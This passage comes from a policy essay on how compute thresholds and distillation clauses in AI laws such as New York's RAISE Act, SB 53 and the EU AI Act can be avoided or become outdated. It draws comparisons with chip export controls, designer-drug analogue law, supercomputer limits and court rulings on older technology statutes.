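The H20 was a much weaker chip for training, so the revised rule had some effect. But the H20 could read its memory faster than the H100, which is valuable for running a finished model. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that the H20 needed a license too, and the company took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for stock it could no longer sell. That summer the government agreed to allow sales again under license.

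Policy has since moved toward allowing more exports. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, an improved H100. A January 2026 rule provided for case-by-case review of chips that scored below 21,000 and had memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Wccftech later reported in a headline that Nvidia expected no revenue from China even though the government had approved H200 sales.

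An agency that can rewrite its own metrics still needs time to do so, and the A800 was on sale for about a year. A long delay before new metrics take effect creates a similar problem. Some companies asked for more time to prepare for the export rules, but the Bureau of Industry and Security replied that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts and acquire key equipment.

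### Gaps in compute tests and some clauses that answer them

Training-compute tests for AI models have several well-known gaps:

- Distillation can give a small model much of a larger one's ability with far less computing.
- Several companies can share the training of one model.
- Better data and methods can produce the same ability with fewer operations.
- A product can combine several models that are each below the threshold.
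- Computation spent when a model is used can improve its answers without adding to the total.

Developers also calculate their own totals, so a dishonest one could report a lower number. That would be concealment, and a revised definition would not prevent it.

Cumulative counting prevents a developer from escaping the definition by dividing its own training into stages. Counting affiliates prevents a large group from hiding its revenue in a sister company, but the state laws count affiliates only for the revenue test and do not combine their computing. Another clause in New York may combine it, because the New York State Senate's amended text defines a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert". Two companies that agreed to train a model in turns would therefore probably count as one developer. The clause would not affect a company that downloads a stranger's model and trains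 it further, because that company is not acting in concert with anyone.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 had two more safeguards of this kind. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required developers to calculate their computing costs at average market prices for cloud computing, so a company with its own chips could not get below the act's cost thresholds by using lower internal prices. Anyone who acquired full intellectual property rights in a frontier model also took over the developer's duties, provided the seller kept none of those rights.

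The 2026 amendment has no equivalent of the transfer clause. It defines a frontier developer as someone who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, so a company that buys a finished model and releases it apparently does not qualify. The seller remains a frontier developer, but the duty to publish a release report applies when a developer deploys a model, and here the buyer deploys it.

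### New York's distillation clause

The 2025 text was also written to cover distilled models. A model counted as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million. It also counted if a developer made it by "applying knowledge distillation" to such a model and spent more than $5 million on computing. The act defined knowledge distillation as any supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities".

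An earlier version of the bill lacked the $5 million floor. A reader commenting on Zvi Mowshowitz's post *RTFB the RAISE Act* pointed out that, under that version, an intern at a hedge fund could have created a frontier model by spending a couple of hundred dollars to distill a very large open one.

Lapowsky, writing for Transformer, reports that supporters wanted the clause to keep foreign companies like DeepSeek, which reportedly trained its models this way, subject to New York's rules. When Governor Kathy Hochul proposed a rewrite without the clause, one of Lapowsky's sources complained that "they just let China off the hook."

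The clause would probably not have covered DeepSeek. The act's duties applied only to a "large developer", one that had spent more than $100 million on training frontier models, counting only each model's final training run. DeepSeek estimated that training V3 cost about $5.6 million. A company that distilled models for $6 million each would have had to make seventeen to pass the threshold.

The larger model also had to be a frontier model. Mowshowitz thought in mid-2025 that only one existing model, xAI's Grok 3, was likely to have taken more than 10^26 operations to train. Grok 3 came out two months after V3, so any American model that DeepSeek might have distilled V3 from was probably below the threshold.

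The clause would mostly have affected laboratories that were already large developers. They would have had to write safety protocols for their bigger distilled models as well as for the originals. That would have been useful, because cheap models often reach more users and do not automatically inherit the original's safeguards, but the effect would have been much smaller than supporters described.

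The objections were exaggerated too. The AI Alliance (2025), which represents open-source developers, warned that obligations on those who "build AI derived from frontier models" could cause start-ups to lose access to open models. The American Innovators Network's *Protect New York’s Tech Economy* objected that the $100 million accumulated over time, so start-ups would bear the same burdens as the largest companies. Encode, an advocacy group that supported the bill, answered that the bill had no provisions about responsibility for "derivative models". Encode was right that a developer would not have been responsible for what others built from its model, although the act counted some distilled models as frontier models. Few start-ups would have spent $100 million on final training runs for frontier models.

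A better objection is that the clause would have been hard to enforce. The attorney general would have had to show which larger model a developer used, that training it had taken more than 10^26 operations, and that the smaller model had similar abilities. Developers do not have to publish the first two facts, and the act included no test for similar abilities.

The March 2026 amendment repealed the whole article, including the clause on distillation, and replaced it with one that does not mention distillation. The governor signed it on March 27, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A summary in The National Law Review still lists distilled models as covered after the amendments, but the text of the amendment contradicts this.

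In a memorandum quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, Governor Hochul gave a general reason for changing the bill, objecting to broad obligations on large-scale models "without adequate specificity". That objection fits the phrase "similar or equivalent capabilities", although the quoted sentence does not mention distillation.

The original RAISE Act extended to smaller models derived from large ones, while California's law counts later modifications to a model, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*. New York later replaced its clause on derived models with California's cumulative counting, which solves a different problem. A distilled model has its own training run, so the operations used to train the larger model do not count toward its total. California's law does not explicitly cover distilled models either, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts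 Responsible AI Safety And Education Act*.

A federal bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026, instead focuses on extraction. Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports the bill's aim because extraction lets foreign competitors benefit from American research without investing comparably. Maldonado also wants changes to protect legitimate research. A ban on extraction might discourage some distillation, but it would not impose safety duties on the developers of distilled models.

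### Designer drugs and "substantially similar"

Drug law has dealt with avoidance for much longer. A chemist can alter a banned molecule slightly, so that the new drug has much the same effect but is not on the list of controlled substances. Congress responded in 1986 with the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act. It treats an unlisted substance like a banned drug if, on the reading most courts have adopted, three things are true:

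1. Its chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a drug on one of the two strictest federal lists.
2. Its stimulant, depressant or hallucinogenic effect is substantially similar or greater, or the seller claims or intends that it is.
3. The seller intends people to consume it.

The U.S. Supreme Court considered the act in *McFadden v. United States* (2015). Stephen McFadden had sold "bath salts", white powders containing synthetic stimulants, to a video store in Virginia. The packages were labeled "not for human consumption", but he had compared the products to cocaine and crystal meth. The act let prosecutors charge him over substances that were not yet on the federal list when he began selling them.

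The act was less successful at giving notice. In *United States v. Forbes* (1992), a federal judge in Colorado dismissed charges over a drug called AET because experts could not agree on whether its structure was substantially similar to that of a listed drug. The judge reasoned that a seller had no fair warning if chemists disagreed. Other courts have mostly upheld the act, but one jury's finding does not bind the next, so prosecutors may need expert evidence about the same substance in each trial.

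*McFadden* also made the seller's knowledge part of what prosecutors must prove. The trial judge had told the jury that it was enough if McFadden knowingly distributed a substance with similar effects and meant people to consume it. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors also had to show either that he knew the law controlled the substance, even if he did not know which substance it was, or that he knew the features that made it an analogue. The Court added that this requirement reduced any vagueness problem because it protects people who do not know what they are selling. It sent the case back to the court of appeals, which upheld some of the convictions and overturned others.

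Congress eventually chose a more precise rule for the most dangerous group of designer drugs. The HALT Fentanyl Act of 2025 permanently bans substances that differ from fentanyl by one or more of five specified kinds of chemical change. Prosecutors no longer have to prove a similar effect, but the ban can also cover compounds that have little or no effect.

Export officials made a similar choice. Their 2022 rule applied to items elsewhere on the control list that "meet or exceed the performance parameters" of the restricted chips. Exporters said this would be burdensome and possibly unworkable, and in 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced it with nine named categories of product. The same performance test still applies within each category, but exporters do not have to run it on products outside those categories.

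### Applying a similarity clause to models

The Analogue Act's test of similar chemical structure would not work if adapted to AI models. Drugs with similar structures often have similar effects, but most large language models, weak or strong, share the same basic architecture. A legislature would have to rely on similar performance alone, as early drafts of SB 1047 did in a clause that lawmakers later dropped.

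A model's origin would be a better substitute for chemical structure. The law could cover a model if it was trained on a frontier model's outputs and scored nearly as well as that model on tests a regulator names. The developer would know where its training data came from and could run the tests, so it would have much better notice of whether the law applied than a seller of bath salts. This would be a clearer version of New York's clause, though it would also need to impose duties on developers that have spent less than $100 million. It would still miss a developer that reached the same ability through its own research.

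The timing of the duties also matters. Under the Analogue Act, a seller can go to prison for sales made before any court had ruled on the substance. A safety law could instead let a regulator designate a particular model as similar, with duties that start only after the developer receives notice. The government's 2025 letter about the H20 worked much like this and made clear which chip needed a license. Nvidia's $4.5 billion charge shows that a late decision can be very expensive for a manufacturer with a large inventory. A developer that only had to publish a safety plan would lose far less, but a designation could not recall model weights it had already released.

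## How definitions age and who may update them

A numerical definition can fail even if nobody tries to avoid it, because the technology changes while the number stays fixed. Ordinary products may come to exceed the number, so that the law covers things its drafters never meant to regulate. Developers may also learn to build something dangerous that stays below the number. The United States had both problems in the 1990s with its export controls on supercomputers.

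### From supercomputers to the PlayStation

The Commerce Department rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. From January 1996, an American company needed a license to sell a computer above 7,000 MTOPS to a civilian buyer in any of 50 countries, including China, Russia and India. For military buyers in those countries, the limit was 2,000. In 1997 Congress required exporters to notify the government before shipping any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to those countries, even to civilians.

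By late 1999, a single desktop chip could exceed the lower limit. *Export Controls* (1999), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, lists AMD's Athlon at 2,130 MTOPS and Motorola's G4 at 2,469. Apple put the G4 in its Power Mac and advertised the computer as so powerful that the U.S. government had classified it as a weapon. This was misleading because the rules also covered civilian goods that might help a foreign military, as TechJunkie explains in *Was Apple’s 1999 Power Mac G4 Really Classified as a Weapon?* The government had also announced a higher limit before the computer went on sale.

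Sony's forthcoming PlayStation 2 was above the notification limit too. Sanger (1999), in *Letting the Chips Fall Where They May*, observed that a Chinese officer could get one from a Toys "R" Us in Hong Kong, where the strict limits did not apply. In July 1999, Commerce Secretary William Daley showed reporters a PlayStation and said the government would have to control it unless the limits rose, according to the White House's *Press Briefing by Chief of Staff John Podesta, Commerce Secretary William Daley* (1999).

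Japan's export law had a similar problem the next year. It required a license to export more than $472 worth of goods with possible military uses. A PlayStation 2 cost $376, so anyone carrying two consoles out of the country needed permission, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sony’s High-Tech Playstation2 Will Require Military Export License*.

The table gives the main changes to the American limits for the 50 or so countries.

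| Date | Limit for civilian buyers | Limit for military buyers |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS | 2,000 MTOPS |
| July 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS | 6,500 MTOPS (from January 2000) |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS | 28,000 MTOPS |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | 85,000 MTOPS |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | 190,000 MTOPS |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops, a new measure | 0.75 weighted teraflops |

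GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) counted seven revisions between 1993 and January 2002, which together raised the limit nearly a thousandfold.

### Why the limits rose

Officials raised the limits because they judged that the newly exempt computers had become too common to control, as GAO pointed out. They did not think these computers were harmless. Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre told reporters at the 1999 briefing that engineers had designed the Stealth fighter on the equivalent of a 100-MTOPS machine. The President's report to Congress that month concluded that computers at every level had significant military uses.

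That was a good reason to stop requiring licenses, because licensing a product sold in toy shops protects nobody. But after several revisions, a limit that rises with availability reflects what is widely sold and is a poor guide to what is dangerous.

The limits also missed some very fast machines, so for a time they covered a games console but not a cluster of computers with many times its power. By 1999, engineers had linked ordinary computers, none of which needed a license, into clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000). That was two and a half times the August 2000 limit. The comparison somewhat overstates what the clusters could do, because they were hard to operate, and a 2001 Defense Department analysis concluded that they did not match a single supercomputer.

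In 2006 the government replaced the measure itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that MTOPS included short operations that cheap multimedia chips performed in large numbers, which could overstate a computer's scientific power by a factor of two. It also failed to separate ordinary clusters from vector computers, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers and mattered more for military work. The new measure counts only high-precision arithmetic and multiplies the speed by 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others. A computer therefore reached the limit of 0.75 at different speeds, in trillions of operations per second:

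vector: 0.75 / 0.9 ≈ 0.83

other: 0.75 / 0.3 = 2.5

The new formula sorted computers better, but its threshold also became outdated. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) raised it again.

Officials also forgot to update some of the numbers. One provision exempted computers of up to 500 MTOPS from a special review of license applications. The exemption became useless in 1998, when the main limit rose to 2,000 MTOPS and computers that slow no longer needed a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security admitted in 2006 that it had repeatedly overlooked this figure. The same could easily happen in AI law, because its thresholds are scattered across rules that must be amended separately. California, New York and Illinois each set a threshold of 10^26 operations by statute. A Treasury rule on investment in Chinese AI uses 10^25,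 or 10^24 for models trained mainly on biological data, as Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn note in *Beyond FLOPs*.

### Bigger training runs and cheaper abilities

A compute threshold for AI models can fail in the same two directions. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. At that pace, the largest training runs grow tenfold in about 17 months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calculates that the largest runs could use about 3,000 times as much compute by 2030 if the trend continues.

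Training runs of a given size are also getting cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $112 million. If rental prices followed that trend, the same run would cost about $15 million five years later, and many more companies could afford it. A frontier AI law with a fixed threshold would then cover models that are no longer at the frontier.

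Better data and methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability. Researchers at Google DeepMind built a model called Griffin that performed about as well as standard models after training on less than a sixth as much text, according to Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn. For a model of the same size, training on that much text takes less than a sixth of the compute.

Suppose the compute needed for a fixed ability falls threefold a year. The time t, in years, that it takes to fall tenfold is given by:

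3^t = 10, so t = log 10 / log 3 ≈ 2.1

An ability that took 10^26 operations to train would thus take 10^25 after about 2.1 years and 10^24 after about 4.2 years. New models with that ability would fall below the American threshold almost immediately and below the EU's after a little over two years.

The threefold rate is one of many estimates. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites a range of threefold to sixtyfold a year, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two- to sixfold. The lowest estimate, 1.6-fold, comes from Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*. The highest, sixtyfold, comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit where Barnett works.

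| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source of the figure | Time from 10^26 to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | Gundlach | 4.9 years |
| 3-fold | Low end of Barnett's range | 2.1 years |
| 6-fold | High end in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 1.3 years |
| 60-fold | MIRI | About 7 months |

These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Gundlach holds the training data and model size fixed, which leaves only improvements in the algorithms. MIRI looks for the least compute that any model has needed to reach a given score by any method, so its figure also includes gains from better data and probably distillation. The broader measure is more relevant for setting a threshold, because a model's danger doesn't depend on whether its abilities came from better algorithms or better data. But MIRI's figure depends on subjective weights for different levels of ability.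 Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of several each year, possibly ten or more, and warns that changing some assumptions could move certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

New methods may also benefit small developers less than the leaders. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to the transformer architecture and a better balance between model size and data, both of which help large models more than small ones. If this pattern holds, dangerous abilities will take longer to drop below the threshold than the averages suggest.

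Another Epoch AI figure is easy to confuse with these. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. That is the cost of using a finished model, which also falls when chips get cheaper or sellers accept lower margins. The rate also varies widely by test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites yearly falls of 24.5-fold on one set of mathematics problems and 3.23-fold on another. Using 13 in the formula above would put the tenfold fall in training compute at 11 months instead of 25.

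### Up or down

Growth in training compute is a reason to raise a threshold, and growth in efficiency is a reason to lower it. Suppose a legislature sets a threshold of 10^26 operations and revisits it after two years. If training compute has grown 25-fold in that time, the legislature would have to raise the threshold to 2.5 × 10^27 to cover only the leading models. If efficiency has improved threefold a year, it would have to lower the threshold ninefold, to about 1.1 × 10^25, to keep covering every model that can do what a 10^26 model could do at the start. The first threshold is 225 times the second.

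Whether a threshold should rise or fall over time depends on the law's purpose. A rising threshold suits a law meant to give the government an early look at new abilities, while a falling one suits a law aimed at a known danger, which remains after the leading laboratories have moved on to newer models. A legislature that asks an agency to keep a threshold "up to date" without choosing between these purposes leaves the main decision to the agency.

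### Computation after training

All these calculations concern training, but developers increasingly improve a model's answers by having it do more computation when people use it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of an ability that takes 10^26 training operations if the model answers in one pass. A model trained with only 10^24 operations might show the same ability by reasoning for longer or making many attempts. None of the compute thresholds counts this extra computation.

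Companies' use of chips has shifted in the same direction. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used about half its computing for research and development in 2025 and half for serving users. In 2024, research and development took a larger share, most of which went to experiments rather than final training runs. If that was still true in 2025, final runs took less than a quarter of OpenAI's computing.

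Adding inference compute to the training total would work badly, because a popular chatbot would pass almost any threshold by answering millions of easy questions, while a model that one person ran for a week on a single dangerous problem might stay below it. The amount of compute used for each task matters more, but it changes with every request, and a developer cannot know it before training.

There are two reasons to think a training threshold will still be useful. Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, point out that for any fixed amount of inference, a model with more training compute tends to do better. Barnett adds that if dangerous results need a lot of inference, people may be able to produce them only on large clusters, which governments can monitor more easily. The second reason is weaker because an ability that needs a large cluster today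 may not need one for long. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less.

### Who may change an AI threshold

Legislatures have assigned the power to update AI definitions in very different ways.

| Law or bill | Who decides | On what criteria | Direction | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
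| EU AI Act | The European Commission, unless the Parliament or Council objects | The state of the art, including better algorithms and hardware | Either | Whenever necessary, with three months for objections, or six if extended |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | The state's Government Operations Agency | Risk of critical harm, federal thresholds, stakeholders' views | Either | By January 2027, then yearly |
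| California SB 53 | The legislature, on the advice of the Department of Technology | Technical developments, other governments' thresholds, ease of use | Either | Yearly advice, then a new bill |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | An Under Secretary of Commerce | Whether the definitions cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, and no others | Up only | A review at least every two years, then at least 180 days' notice |

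The EU's clause gives the widest power. The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, a kind of regulation that fills in or amends details of an EU law, and can also add benchmarks and other indicators. It can designate individual models below the threshold, so it can deal with a dangerous model without changing the threshold first. These powers keep the definition current only if the Commission uses them, and the threshold has apparently stayed at 10^25 since the Act passed in 2024.

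SB 1047 would have kept its compute threshold at 10^26 operations until 2027 and then let the Government Operations Agency set it by regulation. Weil and colleagues say the final bill allowed no updates except an adjustment for inflation, but the bill's text contradicts this. But the agency could not have changed the requirement that training cost more than $100 million, so it could not have covered a cheap but capable model like DeepSeek's, no matter how low it set the compute threshold.

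An earlier version of SB 53 let California's attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer. Lawmakers replaced this power with a yearly report to the legislature to satisfy opponents, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The California Department of Technology took public comments for the first report until June 1, 2026, and must deliver it by January 1, 2027. The legislature doesn't have to act on it, and an ordinary bill passed in 2027 would not take effect until January 2028. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, it would by then be two-thirds lower than when the report was due.

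The Department's instructions also favor certain answers. It must recommend a definition of "frontier model" that covers models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", which favors raising the threshold over time. It must also prefer simple, verifiable definitions, which favors counting operations over testing abilities. The instructions don't require it to consider how dangerous models below the threshold have become, although the legislature recognized that danger in the Act's findings. The Department usually oversees the state's own information technology projects, so it will need outside help to judge AI models.

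The FRONTIER Act's clause contradicts itself. The U.S. House text requires the Under Secretary to set each threshold at the level best calculated to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, considering "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Those advances are the main reason to lower a compute threshold, but the Under Secretary may only raise it. If a model trained with 10^25 operations proved able to plan a major cyberattack, the Under Secretary could publish that finding but would need an act of Congress to cover the model.

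A power only to raise the threshold protects start-ups. A company below the threshold can plan on staying there as long as its own training runs don't grow, and no official can lower the threshold to cover most of Silicon Valley, as David Sacks fears. But if the Under Secretary waits for each scheduled review, even increases may come late. At the current pace, the largest training runs would grow about 56-fold in the two years and 180 days this could take. Anthropic's June framework proposes reviewing thresholds every year, which better suits technology that changes this quickly.

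### Delegation and its critics

The main argument for letting an agency change the number is that it can act faster than a legislature. Weil and colleagues call updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy, because without it a law may soon stop covering what its drafters had in mind. They also say legislatures hesitate because companies dislike surprises, legislators fear that an agency will stretch the law far beyond its purpose, and state agencies may lack the expertise.

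They address the first concern with a fixed schedule of reviews that follow set procedures, and the third with a named, competent updater that has enough data and staff. For the second, they suggest a purpose clause that would let an agency extend the law only to the most advanced models or to those that "materially and substantially increase the risk of harm X". This is a better limit than the FRONTIER Act's because it stops officials from using a law about catastrophes to regulate everyday chatbots, but still lets them lower the threshold when models below it become dangerous.

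Critics of delegation have a strong objection to letting officials whom voters cannot remove change a threshold, since the change can impose duties on a company that has done nothing new. The attorney general was a particularly poor choice for this role in SB 53, because the same office would have decided which developers the law covered and then sued them for violations.

The supercomputer controls show another risk, that an official may depend on the industry for information. The President justified the limit of 190,000 MTOPS with a prediction from the industry that ten named companies would soon sell servers of about that power. GAO contacted the companies and found that only Unisys was selling one by May 2002. Commerce officials had made no formal study of foreign supply because, they said, the industry had made its case informally.

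Congress had tried to prevent this with 1997 legislation that required the President to justify each increase by reporting on foreign availability, possible military uses and the effect on national security. GAO found the reports inadequate in 1999, 2000 and 2002, yet the limits rose each time. The FRONTIER Act similarly requires the Under Secretary to publish the basis for each review. But the supercomputer experience suggests that a duty to give reasons is a weak check unless somebody can reject them. The EU's check is stronger because either the Parliament or the Council can block a change.

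Checks of this kind delay updates. Under the 1997 legislation, Congress had six months to consider the higher military limit announced in July 1999 before it could take effect. In *Statement on Export Controls on High-Performance Computers and Semiconductors*, Clinton (1999) asked for one month instead. A legislature could reduce the delay by matching the check to the size of the change. For example, it could let an agency lower a threshold by up to a factor of three on its own but require a vote for larger reductions.

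Automatic indexing would remove all discretion. In 1999 the computer industry wanted limits indexed to something like the fastest machine in the country, but Hamre told reporters that national security officials had opposed this because they wanted people to judge each change. Their objection applies even more strongly to AI. Indexing a threshold to the largest training run would raise it about fivefold a year, regardless of what the models below it could do, and developers do not have to publish the figures needed to calculate it. Indexing works much better for revenue tests, where the main thing to correct for is inflation, which governments already measure.

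A legislature should expressly state any power it gives an agency. American courts have become less willing to accept an agency's own reading of a vague word, so expressly allowing the agency to change a numerical threshold is much safer than relying on officials to reinterpret "frontier".

### How far a threshold can fall

Repeatedly lowering a compute threshold also has a limit. At half its peak speed, one H100 chip performs about 1.6 × 10^22 operations in a year, roughly 1/6,400 of 10^26. If efficiency improved threefold a year, then in about eight years a year-long run on that single chip could produce an ability that needs 10^26 operations today. At MIRI's sixtyfold rate, it would take about two years to reach that point. The calculation assumes that the trend continues that long and ignores memory limits, which would probably make such a run harder.

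Well before then, the law would cover many harmless models. In mid-2025, Epoch AI had already counted at least 201 models trained with more than 10^23 operations. Barnett concludes that if one consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible. Barnett therefore considers an international agreement that would also restrict research into more efficient training, to keep the threshold meaningful for longer. Such an agreement would go much further than any of these laws. Barnett concedes that it may be hard to enforce, since inspectors would have to establish that no government was running a secret program. For a law that only requires safety plans and incident reports, replacing the measure, as export officials did in 2006, would be far less drastic than restricting research to preserve it.

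## How courts read technology definitions

When nobody updates a definition, courts have to apply the old words to newer technology. Frontier AI laws are too new for us to know how judges will do this, but judges have spent decades applying two American privacy statutes, from 1988 and 1991, to machines and services that did not exist when Congress passed them.

### The autodialer

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA) bans using an "automatic telephone dialing system" to call cellphones, hospital rooms, emergency lines and certain other numbers without consent. It defines such a system as equipment with the capacity "to store or produce telephone numbers to be called ...", and to dial those numbers.

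In 1991, telemarketers had machines that generated phone numbers, either at random or in sequence (555-0001, then 555-0002). These machines could call a fire station or tie up every line of a business with sequential numbers. Telemarketers now mostly use predictive dialers, which call people on a list and time the calls so that a salesperson is free when somebody answers. The numbers come from customer records or purchased data, so the dialer doesn't need to generate them.

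For years, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which administers the Act, and many courts stretched the definition to keep up with new technology, as Cook (2023) recounts in *“Pleas” Don’t Hang Up*. The FCC ruled in 2003 that predictive dialers met the definition. Under its 2015 order, even an ordinary smartphone could meet it, but a federal appeals court set that part of the order aside in 2018.

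The Supreme Court ended the stretching in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021). Noah Duguid had received texts from Facebook warning that someone was trying to get into his account, although he had never had an account or given the company his number. Facebook's system stored numbers and texted them automatically, but it did not use a number generator. The case therefore depended on which verbs the words after the comma modify:

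- On Facebook's reading, the equipment must use a generator either to store numbers or to produce them.
- On Duguid's reading, it must use a generator to produce numbers, or simply store them.

All nine justices sided with Facebook. According to Shanor's *Supreme Court sides with Facebook in narrowing the federal robocall ban*, Justice Sotomayor relied on the grammatical convention that a modifier at the end of a list of parallel verbs normally applies to all of them. She took it from a book by Antonin Scalia and Bryan Garner, who was Duguid's lawyer. Justice Alito agreed with the result but objected to treating such conventions as rules, since they are only presumptions about how people use English.

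Duguid's best argument was that nobody "stores" a number using a number generator. The Court answered that inventors had patented devices that did roughly that, by saving generated numbers to call later. It was more worried that Duguid's reading "would capture virtually all modern cell phones" and expose their owners to penalties of up to $1,500 a call for something like an automatic text reply. The Court chose Facebook's reading, although it makes one verb slightly odd, because Duguid's would make the definition almost unlimited.

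The decision left the dominant technology outside the autodialer ban. A company can use a predictive dialer to call or text a targeted list without breaking that ban, though the Act separately restricts artificial and prerecorded voices. Sotomayor accepted that the number generator might be "senescent", but wrote that Duguid's quarrel was with Congress.

A footnote in her opinion then started a new dispute by mentioning a dialer that uses a generator to decide the order in which to pick numbers from a ready-made list. Marina Soliman, who had signed up for offers from Subway, replied "STOP" to a promotional text and got another four days later. She alleged that Subway's system worked much as the footnote described. In *Soliman v. Subway Franchisee Advert. Fund Tr., Ltd* (2024), the Second Circuit majority held that the generator must create the telephone numbers themselves, not just numbers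 that index a list. Three other federal appeals courts had ruled the same way, though several trial judges had not. The court added that a text message is not a "voice".

The compute thresholds in AI laws have a similar weakness because they too depend on a particular technique, training. If a model gains a dangerous ability through heavy computation during inference, *Duguid* suggests that a court would leave it outside the definition, even if the judges thought it as dangerous as a covered model.

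### From video stores to streaming

The older statute, the Video Privacy Protection Act of 1988 (VPPA), has adapted better. In 1987 a video store clerk gave a reporter a list of 146 films that Robert Bork, a Supreme Court nominee, had rented. Congress responded by passing the VPPA, according to *Blockbuster-era law governing privacy of video rentals gets a fresh look* (Kunzelman, 2026). The act generally forbids a "video tape service provider" to disclose what its customers watch unless they consent. The definition covers any business that rents, sells or delivers "prerecorded video cassette tapes or similar audio visual materials".

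Hulu, a streaming service, argued in 2012 that the Act did not expressly cover digital distribution. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler declined to dismiss the claim on that ground, calling digital distribution "a term that did not exist when Congress enacted the statute", as Courthouse News reported. Halpert and Lucente (2012) note that the ruling also treated people who watched for free as "consumers" who could sue.

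The words "or similar" let the judge read the VPPA's definition more broadly than the TCPA's wording allows. The VPPA's definition also refers to what the customer receives, a recorded film or program, which has changed much less than the equipment that delivers it. Even so, the Ninth Circuit held in 2025 that the definition does not cover ordinary movie theaters.

It is now harder to decide who counts as a "consumer", which the Act defines as a "renter, purchaser, or subscriber of goods or services" from such a provider. Michael Salazar subscribed to a free email newsletter from 247Sports, a college sports site owned by Paramount, and watched videos on the site while logged in to Facebook. He says Facebook's Pixel, tracking code on the site, sent Facebook the name and web address of each video along with his Facebook ID.

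In *Salazar v. Paramount Global* (2025), the Sixth Circuit rejected Salazar's claim by two votes to one. Salazar had argued that the phrase "goods or services" has no limit and so includes a newsletter. The majority reasoned that a general phrase takes its meaning from the words around it. Because the definition of a provider concerns audiovisual materials, the majority concluded that a consumer must rent, buy or subscribe to something audiovisual.

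The Seventh and Second Circuits disagree with the Sixth. According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *A Blockbuster Week for the VPPA*, the Seventh Circuit held in *Gardner v. Me-TV* (2025) that it doesn't matter what a person buys or subscribes to, as long as the seller is a video tape service provider. The Second Circuit had already taken that view in Salazar's separate case against the NBA. The D.C. Circuit agrees with the Sixth.

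Salazar has the better reading. The Act protects only information that links a person to specific video materials or services, so counting newsletter readers as consumers does not turn it into a general privacy law. Congress also included the word "video" in the definition of protected information but left it out of the phrase "goods or services", and courts usually treat such differences as deliberate.

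On January 26, 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case (Baker Botts, *Supreme Court to Take on Definition of Consumer Under VPPA*), and it heard argument on October 14. Justice Kagan called the statute's language "relatively clear" and told Paramount's lawyer that companies could simply get consent. Justice Alito wondered why so many lower-court judges had rejected such a literal reading. Ford (2026), in *The Supreme Court Is Leaning Toward a Digital Privacy Victory*, thought Salazar would probably win, perhaps with some limits. Law360's *Justices Appear Wary Of Broad Reach For Video Privacy Law* emphasized the justices' doubts. The Court had not ruled as of October 31, according to the advocacy group People Power United (2026), and the justices normally decide a term's cases by early July.

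Even a clear ruling on who counts as a "consumer" would not settle what makes information "personally identifiable". Bloomberg Government's *Splintered Video Privacy Rulings Won’t Be Fixed by Supreme Court* (2026) reports that trial courts disagree on this. Some companies may still escape the Act because of how they structure their data.

### Who has the last word on an unclear term

Under *Chevron* (1984), a court that found a statute silent or ambiguous had to accept the federal agency's interpretation if it was permissible, even if the judges would have chosen another. The Supreme Court ended this rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and courts must now decide for themselves what a statute means. An agency's interpretation can still persuade them, especially if the agency adopted it when the law was new and has kept to it since.

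Under *Loper Bright*, an agency can still control a definition if Congress gives it that power. The opinion gives several examples of statutes that do so. The table compares three ways of writing a statute.

| What Congress wrote | Example | What the court decides |
|---|---|---|
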